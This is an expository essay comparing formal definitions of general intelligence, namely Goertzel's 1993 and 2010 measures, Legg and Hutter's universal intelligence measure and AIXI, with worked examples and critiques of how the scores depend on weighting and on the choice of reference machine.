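Taking the maximum over A is an odd choice for a definition of general intelligence, because it requires a range of environments but not a range of goals. A trading program might make money in almost any market, however erratic, but be unable to do anything else. If it scores 90 for trading and zero for everything else, while a person scores 30 on each of a hundred different functions, the formula gives the program 90 and the person 30. A chess computer is less of a problem because its environment is so predictable.

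A defender could answer that A may combine many goals. It could reward good moves at a chessboard, good cooking in a kitchen and tact at a funeral. Optimising this combined function is harder than optimising any of its parts, so a versatile person could score highly. This helps, but a specialist still scores higher if its one task is difficult enough.

The maximum also gives high scores to agents that nobody would call intelligent. One example is a device that scrambles every incoming signal by a fixed and very long recipe. There is a function A that equals 1 when the device's output is the correctly scrambled signal and 0 otherwise. The device maximises A in every environment, and A can be arbitrarily hard to compute because the recipe can be arbitrarily long. By Definition 4.5, the device could therefore outscore any human. The condition that *Chaotic Logic* places on functions would exclude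 it if the recipe leaves no learnable structure in the output.

Adding up goals, as in 2002, would put the versatile person well ahead of the trading program. A smaller problem is that it could count chess on a wooden board and chess on a plastic board as two achievements. In his 2021 overview, Goertzel instead measures breadth separately from capability. His "intellectual breadth" is the entropy of an agent's competence, which is high when the competence is spread evenly over many situations. If all situations have equal weight, an agent that is equally good in a hundred of them has a breadth of about 6.6 bits, and one that is good in a single situation has a breadth of zero. The trading program would then be capable but narrow, as most people would say.

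None of these changes deals with brute force. The difficulty term in Definition 4.5 reflects how much computing a problem requires, but nothing in the formula reflects how much the agent uses. In 2002 Goertzel pointed out that a program of a few hundred lines could achieve arbitrarily great intelligence by his definition if it had practically unlimited memory and speed. At every moment it would search all programs up to some enormous size for a simple one that would probably have achieved its goals in the past, and run it. He regarded this as proof that the hard part of building an intelligent machine is efficiency. Because the program succeeds by trying everything, it also gives us reason to doubt that intelligence is only a matter of achieving goals.

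### Who supplies the goal?

Definition 4.5 doesn't require anyone to pick a particular A, but each A is still a standard that comes from outside the agent. Goertzel anticipated the objection that this is unfair because an agent may develop its own A during its life. He replied that one would then have to ask what it means to develop an A intelligently. Answering that requires another standard, and he thought one always arrives at a value judgement eventually.

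Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence: The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, think that definitions of intelligence that start with a given goal leave out the most important part. They criticize Legg and Hutter's definition and Goertzel's later phrase about complex goals. They don't discuss his 1993 formula, but much of their criticism applies to it too. All these definitions assume a finished agent, a clear boundary between the agent and its environment, and a goal that makes some outcomes better than others. Weinbaum and Veitas argue that general intelligence begins earlier, when an agent forms or identifies the problems it will go on to solve. A "universal goal" covering every possible goal wouldn't remove the need to choose among goals, since any actions that served some would work against others.

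They propose the term "open-ended intelligence" for the process in which agents, boundaries and goals take shape. One illustration is an argument between two people. Either may suddenly understand the other and change her mind, or the two may find they disagree more deeply than they thought. If the two settle a point, they share a position that neither held as a goal at the start. Another is a baby learning to talk. Nothing it says at first is clear, so it can't be choosing its words to fit a meaning it already has.

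The criticism identifies a real gap. The animal in the valley has a ready-made goal, but someone choosing a career has to work out what would count as success, and doing this badly seems like a failure of intelligence. Weinbaum and Veitas also object that an agent can affect a given environment only in limited ways, and that other agents with developing goals have no proper place in it. This fits the 1993 model less well, because in Goertzel's equations the agent and the environment change each other at every step, and the environment can include other people. But the rules of change are fixed in advance, and Weinbaum and Veitas would presumably object to that too.

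Weinbaum and Veitas admit that one can never speak clearly of their alternative, open-ended intelligence, and they attribute a limited form of intelligence to stars, rivers and buildings. It is hard to see how anyone could use such a concept to compare a rat with a person. They offer it as a complement to the usual definition, and it works better in that role than as a replacement.

Goertzel has moved closer to their view. In 2021 he praised Weinbaum's doctoral thesis on the subject and accepted that intelligence is open-ended, so no single number or set of numbers can capture it. He came to treat skill at achieving goals as one of several things worth measuring in an intelligent system, alongside joy, growth and choice.

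### The well-adapted cockroach

A simpler way to make "appropriately" precise would be to define an intelligent agent as one well adapted to its environment. Robert Sternberg held a similar view, that intelligent thought is directed at adapting to an environment, shaping it or selecting a different one. The animal in the valley could learn the rule about storms, store food for bad days, or move to another valley. Goertzel saw the appeal of a definition that doesn't favour any particular culture or species, but he objected that cockroaches are very well adapted to their environment, probably better than people are, and this doesn't make them intelligent.

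Sternberg replied that the mental components of intelligence are the same in every culture, as is the importance of coping with novelty and making new skills automatic. Only the behaviour that shows these abilities varies from place to place. So an animal that only carries out old routines well is adapted but not very intelligent. Goertzel called Sternberg's view a powerful statement, close to his own belief in a universal structure of intelligence, but he thought psychology lacked the tools to make it rigorous.

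The valley shows what a more exact version might look like. Suppose an insect hatches with the rule "site B after a storm, site A after a calm day" already in its nervous system. From its first morning it does as well as the best learner ever will. The difference appears only in other valleys, such as one where the rule is reversed or one where the weather has no effect on the food. The long-run success rates are:

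| Strategy | Original valley | Reversed valley | Valley with no rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always site A | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Yesterday's site | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Inborn rule | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Learning from experience | 80% | 80% | 50% |

The insect succeeds half the time when averaged over the original and reversed valleys, no more often than an animal that always visits site A. The learner succeeds 80% of the time. Goertzel's formula accounts for this difference through b, the proportion of environments in which the agent does well. The insect and the learner would both still score low, because the formula also accounts for difficulty and this problem is easy enough to solve with two lines of instructions.

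Real cockroaches are harder to exclude. They live in kitchens, sewers and forests, which are unpredictable enough to make survival a difficult function to optimise. If A stands for survival value, cockroaches might score quite highly under Definition 4.5. One answer is to judge the individual rather than the species. A species can flourish while most of its young die, so a typical individual may be rather bad at surviving. Weinbaum and Veitas would answer differently. They accept that all organisms are intelligent, since their behaviour solves the problems of their surroundings so well, but they hold that natural evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else. On this view, most of the credit for the cockroach's success goes to evolution. That is difficult to express using Definition 4.5, because evolution has no obvious A to maximise.

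### Estimating the quantity

After giving his 1993 definition, Goertzel admitted that there was "no apparent means of estimating the intelligence of any given entity" by it. An examiner would have to consider every possible A, work out how hard each is to optimise, and find out how the agent would perform in all environments of a given sensitivity.

Because the definition covers "all environments," it has to specify how much each one counts. Most possible environments are as patternless as most long strings of digits, and no agent could do better than any other in them. If every environment counted equally, people and cockroaches would get nearly the same score. A usable version therefore has to give some environments more weight than others.

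In 2002 Goertzel wasn't sure that formalising his definition added much, because it involved several arbitrary decisions and nobody had yet used the formal version in a calculation or a proof. He had become more hopeful by the time of *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence* (Goertzel, 2010), which introduces pragmatic general intelligence, a measure with chosen weights for goals and environments, and describes how to estimate it from observations of a real system. The choice of weights remains contentious. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, similarly describes generality as the ability to predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but it doesn't explain how to quantify environments, which a formal definition would require.

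## How does Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure work?

Goertzel's 1993 definition didn't specify how much each environment should count. Legg and Hutter give more weight to environments that can be described by shorter programs. They derive the rest of their measure by translating their informal definition of intelligence, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into mathematics phrase by phrase.

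### Signals and rewards

The agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent answers with an action, and the cycle repeats. Each reward is a number from 0 to 1. If o, r and a stand for observation, reward and action, the record of the first three cycles is

o₁ r₁ a₁ o₂ r₂ a₂ o₃ r₃ a₃.

Legg and Hutter write the agent as π and the environment as μ. Given the record so far, π specifies the probability of each possible action, and μ specifies the probability of each possible observation and reward. The agent's internal workings don't matter, so it could be a learning program, a machine that ignores its surroundings and prints the digits of √e, or a person pressing buttons.

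In the game of guessing coin tosses, which they call the Two Coins Game, the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. With fair coins, μ amounts to a small table:

| Guess | No heads | One head | Two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25%, reward 1 | 50%, reward 0 | 25%, reward 0 |
| One | 25%, reward 0 | 50%, reward 1 | 25%, reward 0 |
| Two | 25%, reward 0 | 50%, reward 0 | 25%, reward 1 |

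(The table corrects an error in the formula in Legg and Hutter's paper, which gives each losing outcome the combined probability of both, so the probabilities add up to more than 1.) An agent that always guesses "one" has a very simple π that ignores the record, while a learner's π makes "two" more likely as more double heads appear in the record.

### Capping the total reward

An agent can be less successful than another over a short period but more successful over a longer one. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn a reward of 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, earning 0.2 on average, and then earns 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles, the quick agent has a total of 90 and the explorer has 36. The explorer catches up at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that.

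The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed factor per cycle. With a factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth 0.42 ten cycles away and about 0.004 a hundred away, so the agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. But whatever the factor, some tasks need longer planning than it encourages. The same agent would also get different scores with different factors, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition.

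They therefore drop the discount and only admit environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1. An agent's success in an environment is then its expected total reward:

V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …, which is at most 1.

The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because a player can keep winning forever. One fix is to make a win worth a half in the first round, a quarter in the second, and so on. Another is to make each win worth 0.001 and stop after 1,000 rounds. Suppose each coin lands heads four times in five, and a player guesses "one" for 20 rounds before switching to "two". With halving rewards, the player's expected total is 0.32, the same as for a player who never switches, because the rewards left after 20 rounds are tiny. In the 1,000-round game, the player's expected total is 0.63, close to the best possible expected total of 0.64.

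Both versions belong to the set of environments. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) explains that the measure doesn't need a discount factor because every possible balance between early and late rewards occurs in some environment.

Legg and Hutter explain why they cap rewards, which seems strange if the environment is the real world, by saying that the world contains no rewards, only states that someone interprets as good or bad, as a person does when a hot stove causes pain. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observed the world and issued rewards, and the cap would apply to that system. For simplicity, they make the goal system part of the environment. They don't put it under the agent's control because a perfect agent could then award itself the maximum reward forever, much as people can use drugs to interfere with their own pleasure and pain.

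### Computable environments

The "wide range of environments" should be as wide as possible, but Legg and Hutter include only environments whose probabilities a program can calculate. This excludes environments that have no finite description. Nobody could run these on a computer, and most would have little structure for an agent to learn.

This still leaves infinitely many environments, with no limit on how complex they can be. They can also be random, because only the probabilities have to be computable. A very short program can assign equal probabilities to heads and tails, even though no program can predict the tosses of a fair coin. Legg and Hutter add that no law in standard physics breaks the rule, even in chaotic systems or quantum theory. They argue that if someone discovered such a law, a computable approximation to the universe would still be extremely accurate in a huge range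 of situations.

### Why simpler environments count for more

No measure can give infinitely many environments the same weight, because any equal share above zero would add up to infinity. Some critics, including Edmonds, have argued that universal intelligence is impossible because of the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no method beats any other when every problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply because their measure weights environments unequally.

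Legg and Hutter choose the weights by considering what an agent can reasonably believe about its surroundings. Many hypotheses will fit whatever it has seen so far. Someone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 will say 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 gives the same four numbers followed by 58. People prefer 10 because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the evidence is the best one. Scoring 10 as the correct answer on an IQ test relies on the same principle.

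Legg and Hutter turn the principle into numbers using Kolmogorov complexity. If K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes environment μ, the weight of μ is 2^(−K(μ)). Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth. The weight of μ is the chance of producing its shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The reference machine accepts no program that is the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1.

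Following Occam's razor can lead to a bad result in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player keeps the note after answering "Yes" and loses it after answering "No". By the thirteenth note, any intelligent player will be saying "Yes" every time, but the questioner has secretly decided to shoot the player for saying "Yes" to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the connection between answers and money might say "No" and survive. Legg and Hutter still consider "Yes" the intelligent answer, because intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed given the evidence.

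The weights make "Yes" the better policy overall. A program for the deadly game must include everything in the program for the honest game, plus an exception for round 13. If the exception takes ten more bits, the deadly game has about a thousandth of the honest game's weight. In another deadly game, "No" is the fatal answer in round 13. It takes about as many bits to describe, so the two deadly games roughly cancel out.

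Legg adds that the simplest hypothesis doesn't always suggest the best choice. If many slightly more complex hypotheses support the same alternative, their combined weight can be greater.

### The formula

The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

E is the set of all computable environments with capped rewards, which makes "a wide range of environments" precise. V(π, μ) is how well the agent π achieves its goal in the environment μ. The goal has no symbol of its own because the environment determines what earns a reward. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) applies Occam's razor. Σ adds up the products of weight and V for all the environments, and the total, Υ (upsilon), lies between 0 and 1.

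The formula has an equivalent form, which appears in an earlier and shorter paper, Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. It combines all the environments into a single weighted mixture, ξ, and the agent's intelligence is its expected reward in that mixture, V(π, ξ). This is like a lottery that drops the agent into an environment drawn at random, without telling it which one. Simple environments come up often and complex ones rarely, and Υ is the reward that the agent can expect before the draw. (The weights may add up to less than 1, in which case the rest of the tickets pay nothing.)

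### Complexity and difficulty

A complex environment can be easy to succeed in, although psychologists often describe intelligence as the ability to deal with complexity. Legg and Hutter give the example of an environment with intricate relationships between actions and observations that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Describing this environment takes a long program, and an agent would struggle to predict what it will observe next, but even an agent that does nothing is guaranteed to succeed.

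They suggest that a problem is difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. In the example, the simplest good solution is to do nothing, so the problem is easy although the environment is complex.

The measure weights environments by complexity rather than by difficulty because Occam's razor concerns how likely a description of the world is to be true, not how hard it is to earn reward there. If a simple environment and a complex one both always give the maximum reward, they are equally easy, but an agent with no other evidence should consider the simple one more likely. Weighting by difficulty would not reward agents for judging this correctly.

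Legg later conceded that weighting by the simplest good solution "may have some merit". Some prediction programs combine the predictions of many smaller rules, called "experts", and give more weight to the simpler ones. This amounts to weighting by the complexity of solutions, and Legg notes that it can work well in practice.

Environments that always give the maximum reward add the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't affect which of two agents ranks higher. They also ensure that no agent scores zero.

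### Ranking simple agents

An agent that acts at random earns little beyond this guaranteed reward. It can't exploit even the simplest regularity, so Legg and Hutter rank it lowest, except for agents that try to fail.

Deep Blue also scores very low because it excels only at chess, and the chess environment has a small weight. If describing chess and an opponent took 1,000 bits, playing perfectly could add no more than 2^(−1000) to Deep Blue's score, which is a decimal point followed by about 300 zeros before the first nonzero digit.

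Legg noticed that a program that can learn only to predict endless strings of 0s or endless strings of 1s would outrank Deep Blue on this measure. The program is useless in almost every environment, but the ones it can handle have very short descriptions. Legg admitted that this ranking is counterintuitive, and explained that the measure strongly emphasizes solving simple problems. He thought that such extreme cases arise only with artificial specialists, since any person who can play chess can also learn to continue a row of zeros.

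The next agent is a simple table learner. It records the average reward that followed each combination of observation and action. It takes the action with the best average for its current observation 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random to keep exploring. Almost every environment has some structure that this agent can use, so it beats both the random agent and Deep Blue.

The table learner still does badly in some very simple environments. In one, the agent chooses "up" or "down", observes nothing, and receives a reward of 2^(−k) in cycle k if its action differs from its previous one, so the best policy is to alternate. The table learner keeps one average for "up" and one for "down", but neither action is better in itself, and the averages don't show that switching is rewarded. It therefore tends to repeat whichever action has the higher average, and gets no reward when it does.

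An agent whose table also covers the previous step can solve this problem. It finds that "down" is rewarded after "up", and "up" after "down", so it starts alternating. Legg and Hutter argue that it can adapt to any regularity the simpler table learner can, and to others, so it should score higher.

That seems right on the whole, but a bigger table takes longer to fill. With ten possible observations and two actions, the simple learner has 20 averages to estimate. An agent that also uses the previous observation and action has 400, even before counting past rewards. If the previous step is irrelevant, this agent may learn more slowly and earn less reward. Legg and Hutter claim only that it does better "in general", and they support this with the example rather than a proof for the whole sum.

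Even the agent with the longer memory chooses actions based only on its next reward. Legg and Hutter's playground slide example shows why this is a weakness. In cycle k, an agent at the bottom can rest for a reward of 2^(−k−4) or climb for no reward. From the top, it slides down in the next cycle whatever it does, and the reward for sliding in cycle k is 2^(−k). Because resting gives a larger immediate reward than climbing, the agent rests unless one of its random actions takes it up the ladder.

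An agent that adds up its estimates of the next two rewards will climb. From the first cycle onwards, resting forever earns a total of 1/16, while alternately climbing and sliding earns 1/3. This agent scores higher than the short-sighted one because it takes more of the future reward into account, and V measures total reward over time.

Having a longer memory and planning further ahead should raise an agent's score again. But Legg and Hutter say that once agents become more complex, it is usually difficult to prove which of two has the higher score.

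### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, is at the top of the scale. An agent that already knew its environment could consider every possible sequence of future actions and observations, weight each outcome by its probability, and take the action that leads to the highest expected reward, assuming that it will continue to choose well. AIXI does not know its environment, so it makes the same calculation using the mixture ξ, in which every computable environment μ starts with the weight 2^(−K(μ)). Environments then gain or lose weight according to how well they predict the agent's experience.

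For example, a version of AIXI might consider only two environments, the Two Coins Game with fair coins and the same game with coins that each land heads 80% of the time. Describing the bias takes three more bits, so the biased game starts with one eighth of the fair game's weight. The probability that both coins land heads is 0.25 in the fair game and 0.64 in the biased one, so each time this happens, the biased game's weight relative to the fair game's is multiplied by 2.56.

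After one double head, the biased game has 0.32 times the weight of the fair one, and "one" is still the better guess, with a 46% chance of winning against 34% for "two". After a second double head, the ratio rises to 0.82, and AIXI switches to "two", which has a 43% chance against 42% for "one", although the coins are still more likely to be fair than biased. AIXI doesn't need to look further ahead here because a guess doesn't affect the coins. In most environments it would have to examine every possible future.

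AIXI's position at the top follows from the definitions. Universal intelligence is expected reward in the mixture ξ, and AIXI chooses its actions to maximise expected reward in ξ, although Legg notes that one must first remove the discount factor from the original version of AIXI. The measure also derives from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built to fit AIXI. AIXI's top rank is therefore not independent evidence that the measure is right.

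Hutter proved that in any class of environments where a general agent can eventually learn to perform optimally, a version of AIXI built for that class will do so. But in some environments, no general agent can. In one of his examples, the agent faces two unmarked doors, one leading to endless reward and the other to none, and can never go back. AIXI, like any other agent, has to guess which door to take.

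Learning can also be very slow. If only one of 1,024 buttons gives a reward, it takes about ten bits to specify which, but any agent with no hints about the right button will need about 500 presses on average to find it. Each extra bit doubles the average search time.

Legg cited a proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter (2015) later showed, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, that every agent is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so this property does not set AIXI apart. They concluded that AIXI's optimality is relative to the choice of reference machine.

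### Generality, human bias and human scores

Legg and Hutter find it hard to imagine a more general measure, because theirs includes every environment that a computer could simulate. They argue that a broader measure would have to test agents on a well-defined problem that no program could present. That would seem to contradict the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a Turing machine can carry out any well-defined calculation procedure.

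Legg and Hutter also claim to have removed human bias. The result of an ordinary intelligence test depends on which kinds of problem its designers include and how much weight they give each one, and those choices reflect their culture and theories. Universal intelligence relies on program length instead. No model of computation proposed so far has proved more powerful than a Turing machine, which suggests to them that computation isn't the product of any one culture. They conclude that the measure is "in no way anthropocentric", though they concede that a different reference machine could change the ranking of agents.

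In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) suggest that a tester who wants human knowledge to count could measure each environment's complexity relative to a body of background information such as Wikipedia. Environments that resemble the human world would then have shorter descriptions and therefore more weight.

The main drawback Legg and Hutter acknowledge is that nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. In its pure form, the measure is useful only for theoretical work, such as comparing agents that have exact mathematical descriptions. A practical test would need a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity.

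Legg and Hutter are also unsure how well people would do. A person should be able to spot and exploit the structure of a very simple environment, but much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses. They wonder whether people might not score very high compared to some machine learning algorithms, and say it is difficult to know without experiments.

The doubt comes from how the measure avoids human bias. A busy street would take far more bits to describe than a chessboard, so the reasoning that gives Deep Blue almost no credit for playing chess would give a person even less for crossing the road.

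## Where do the two definitions agree, and where do they part?

Walking through city streets adds almost nothing to an agent's universal intelligence, though Goertzel gives it as an example of a task that machines found harder than chess. This is surprising because the two definitions sound so alike. Weinbaum and Veitas, in *Open Ended Intelligence*, say that Goertzel's emphasizes the real world more but judge that the two fundamentally agree. Legg and Hutter seem to have thought so too. Goertzel had claimed that an AI system he was developing could, with enough resources, do arbitrarily well on the ranking of agents from which they derived their measure. From this they inferred that he saw no serious conflict between the two definitions.

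The definitions do have a good deal in common. Both judge an agent from the outside, by what it achieves, and both allow its actions to change the environment. Neither lets one agent gain an advantage over another from pure noise. They differ on five other points, and Goertzel's 2010 revision, which Legg and Hutter's work largely inspired, changes his position on most of them:

| | Goertzel, 1993 | Legg and Hutter | Goertzel, 2010 |
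|---|---|---|---|
| Which environments count? | Those with a given sensitivity | All computable ones with capped rewards | Any set the examiner chooses |
| How much does each count? | Unspecified | Half as much for each extra bit of program | As much as the examiner decides |
| Where do goals come from? | An outside standard, A | Rewards built into the environment | A separate list of goals with their own weights |
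| Do the agent's resources matter? | No | No | Only in the "efficient" version |
| Can a specialist score high? | Yes, if its task is hard enough | Only if its task is very simple | Yes, if its task has a large weight |

### What a few bits are worth

Suppose one environment has a complexity of 5 bits and another has 20, so their weights are 1/32 and 1/1,048,576. If an agent improves its result in the 5-bit environment by 0.01, its universal intelligence rises by about 0.0003. Going from complete failure to complete success in the 20-bit environment raises it by about 0.00000095, roughly 1/328 as much.

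Complex environments still matter as a group, because there are far more of them. About a million different strings have 20 bits, and an agent that mastered 328 environments of that complexity would make up the difference. A general skill, such as remembering what happened last time, might help in thousands of them.

However, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that the environments' total weight can't exceed 1, so a finite number of them determines all but an arbitrarily small part of any agent's score, though that number could be enormous.

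Hibbard also questions whether simple environments should count for more. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, such as explanations of data, but in Legg and Hutter's measure the programs are questions, and longer ones are arguably harder. He worries that a lucky early choice in a simple environment may count for more than good choices in a very difficult one. Goertzel's 1993 formula is closer to what Hibbard suggests, since it multiplies success by difficulty. But Hibbard concedes that the weights cannot keep increasing forever, because with infinitely many environments and a finite total, they must eventually shrink towards zero. He also accepts that one might want to weight environments by their probability, which is Legg and Hutter's reason for favouring short programs.

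### Short programs with unpredictable results

An environment with a short program can still be very hard to predict. For example, an environment could start with x = 0.2 and replace x with 4x(1 − x) in each cycle, while the agent guesses whether the next value will be above or below one half. The agent never sees x, only whether its guess was right. A few lines of code can run this environment, so it has a fairly large weight. Yet for almost every starting value, the record of highs and lows has the same statistics as a series of fair coin tosses. An agent that looked for common sequences in the record would probably be right about half the time, while one that worked out the rule and the starting value could be right every time. AIXI would eventually work them out because it considers every program.

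Conversely, an environment can have a tiny weight and still become predictable. Suppose someone tosses a coin a thousand times, records the results, and replays the recording forever. The program has to contain the whole recording, so it takes about a thousand bits, which gives the environment a weight of around 2^(−1000). But after the first thousand results, anyone who wrote them down can predict the rest perfectly.

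Program length and unpredictability are therefore separate properties. A clock, a fair coin and the rule 4x(1 − x) all have short programs, so Legg and Hutter give them broadly similar weights, whereas Goertzel would rule out the clock as too predictable. Legg and Hutter include the environments he prefers but give them no extra weight for being unpredictable. A real street has a tiny weight because its description is long, not because it is unpredictable.

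### Choosing the reference machine

Changing the reference machine changes every program length by at most some constant, but each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a difference of 11 bits can change that weight by a factor of 2,048. *AI Evaluation* (2014) attributes the measure's heavy dependence on the machine to its emphasis on very small environments.

Hibbard showed how bad this can get by designing a machine that favours one environment. Suppose the favourite is chess against a strong opponent. The machine follows three rules:

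- If the program is the single digit 1, run the chess environment.
- If the program starts with between one and ten 0s followed by a 1, produce nothing.
- If the program starts with eleven 0s, remove them and run the rest on an ordinary machine.

This machine is still universal, since it can run anything an ordinary one can, with programs 11 bits longer. But chess now has a weight of one half, and all other environments together have at most 1/2,048. If Deep Blue gets an expected reward of 0.9 at chess, its universal intelligence is at least 0.45. A person who gets 0.5 at chess and the maximum everywhere else scores no more than 0.2505, so on this machine Deep Blue is much more intelligent than the person.

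Leike and Hutter took the analysis further and reached conclusions they call "entirely negative", although Hutter had helped to invent the measure. They begin by contrasting agents with predictors. A program that predicts tomorrow's weather receives the correct answer the next day, whatever it predicted, so poor starting assumptions cause only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent learns only about the actions it takes. If its assumptions lead it never to open a certain door, it may never get the evidence that would correct them.

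The proof uses a "dogmatic prior", which can be built around any rule of behaviour that a program can follow, such as "do nothing". The prior includes an environment that behaves like the usual mixture of all environments while the agent obeys the rule, but gives it zero reward forever once it disobeys. This environment has a hundred times the weight of the usual mixture. An obedient agent never sees any evidence against it, because the two look identical as long as the agent obeys. Suppose the agent can expect a reward of 0.3 by doing nothing. If it disobeys, it has about a 1% chance of still getting any reward, and that reward can't exceed 1, so disobeying is worth about 0.01 at most. AIXI, the agent that maximises expected reward, will therefore do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than that.

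AIXI can therefore have almost the lowest possible universal intelligence if its designer builds it with one reference machine and the examiner scores it with another. The examiner can also rig the measure against a given AIXI by giving 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Hibbard described a similar trap in 2008. Any behaviour that a program can carry out, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine.

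Leike and Hutter can even give every agent the same intelligence score, provided that the agents live for a fixed number of steps. Their machine adds a secret random string to each environment, and the string determines at each step whether the agent's two possible actions are swapped. Both actions then have the same consequences on average, so the agent's choices don't affect its score.

AIXI is therefore the most intelligent agent only when the measure uses the same reference machine as AIXI. Leike and Hutter don't show that every reference machine gives absurd results, and they describe the machines in their proofs as unnatural. Legg and Hutter had expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, and reported that natural choices of machine didn't much affect their ranking of simple agents.

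Nobody has managed to define a natural machine, though. Markus Müller imagined jumping at random from machine to machine, with more frequent jumps to machines that are easier to simulate, and looked for a stable set of probabilities. He proved that none exists. Another idea is to accept only machines that can translate to and from a trusted machine using short programs. Someone must still choose the trusted machine, and the rule may not keep out bad ones, since the machine in the "do nothing" example needs only 7 extra bits to imitate an ordinary machine. For now, a ranking of two agents is trustworthy only if it stays the same across many ordinary reference machines.

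Leike and Hutter trace AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp that explores much more. Whatever the reference machine, its average performance eventually approaches the best possible from its current situation. But it has to try actions that it knows are probably very harmful or dangerous. It could also meet the standard by falling into a trap where it can earn hardly any reward, because no agent could do better from there.

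### If every environment counted equally

Hibbard proved that weighting all environments equally, one possible response to rigged machines, can make the measure useless. He replaced Legg and Hutter's infinite set with finite machines, partly because Pei Wang had convinced him that the definition should include limited resources. He also cited an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10⁹⁰ bits of information, which would make it a finite machine too.

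In Hibbard's model, an environment has a fixed number of possible states, and all environments of the same size have equal weight. He also requires that an environment never return to an earlier state. He argues that the physical universe meets this seemingly artificial condition because some irreversible process is always happening somewhere.

Suppose rewards can only be 0 or 1. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a particular action in a particular state, there is an otherwise identical one that gives 0. The agent can't tell the two apart before it acts, and it can't use what it learns afterwards because it never returns to that state. At each step, then, half of the environments give a reward of 1 whatever the agent does, so every agent, whether a person or a stone, has an expected reward of one half.

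Legg and Hutter's unequal weights avoid this result. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defends that approach for machine learning generally, arguing that a universal bias towards simplicity can let one algorithm succeed in all interesting kinds of problem. Hibbard agrees that the weights must allow agents to predict the future from the past, but he wants a less abstract way of choosing them, so that no single environment can dominate.

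Hibbard proposes writing environments as programs in an ordinary programming language, with a minimum and a maximum length, and using numbers for actions and observations. In short numerical programs, a slightly different action usually produces a slightly different result, as when a driver turns the steering wheel a little further. An agent could then use its experience of similar situations even if no situation repeated exactly. This is close to Goertzel's requirement that past patterns should help predict later ones. In a later journal article, *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, Hibbard (2011) again argued that the reference machine must be constrained for the measure to be unbiased.

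### Pragmatic general intelligence

Goertzel's answer in 2010 was to let the examiner choose the weights. The agent's pragmatic general intelligence is

Π(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × V(π, μ, g, T),

summed over environments μ, goals g and periods of time T. The weight of the environment is ν(μ), and γ(g, μ) is the weight of the goal in that environment. For example, finding shelter might have a large weight in a forest and none at a chessboard. The factor τ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that length of time and 0 if it doesn't, since nobody should judge a farmer's harvest after one afternoon. V is the reward that the agent can expect for pursuing the goal over the period.

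Goertzel describes this as a slightly generalised version of Legg and Hutter's measure. One difference is that the agent receives the goal as an input, while Legg and Hutter's agent has to work it out from its rewards. Acting on a given goal is a useful ability that trial and error doesn't test.

A small example shows how much depends on the weights. Suppose there are only two environments, a street and a chessboard, with one goal in each:

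| | Result on the street | Result at chess | Score if the street has weight 0.8 | Score if chess has weight 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Chess program | 0 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The person wins easily with the first set of weights and loses with the second. Nothing about either agent has changed.

The efficient version also takes account of the computing resources the agent uses. If η(Q) is the probability that the agent uses Q units of resources on a task, its efficient pragmatic general intelligence is

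Π_eff(π) = Σ ν(μ) × γ(g, μ) × τ(g, μ, T) × [η(Q) / Q] × V(π, μ, g, T),

now summed over the possible values of Q as well. An agent that earns 0.9 with 100 units gets 0.009 for the task, and one that earns 0.3 with 10 units gets 0.03. This fixes the problem of brute force, but dividing by resources can favour agents that hardly do anything. If a task gives away a reward of 0.01 to everyone, an idle agent that uses 0.001 units gets a score of 10. A competent agent that earns 0.9 with one unit gets only 0.9. Goertzel's 2021 overview mentions an alternative that avoids the division, which is to treat saving time, memory and energy as separate objectives and balance them against success at the agent's other goals.

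Breadth is the third quantity. For each combination of environment, goal and period, the examiner calculates the agent's success per unit of resources and multiplies it by the weights. Dividing each result by the total gives a set of shares, p₁, p₂ and so on, that add up to 1. The agent's breadth is their entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

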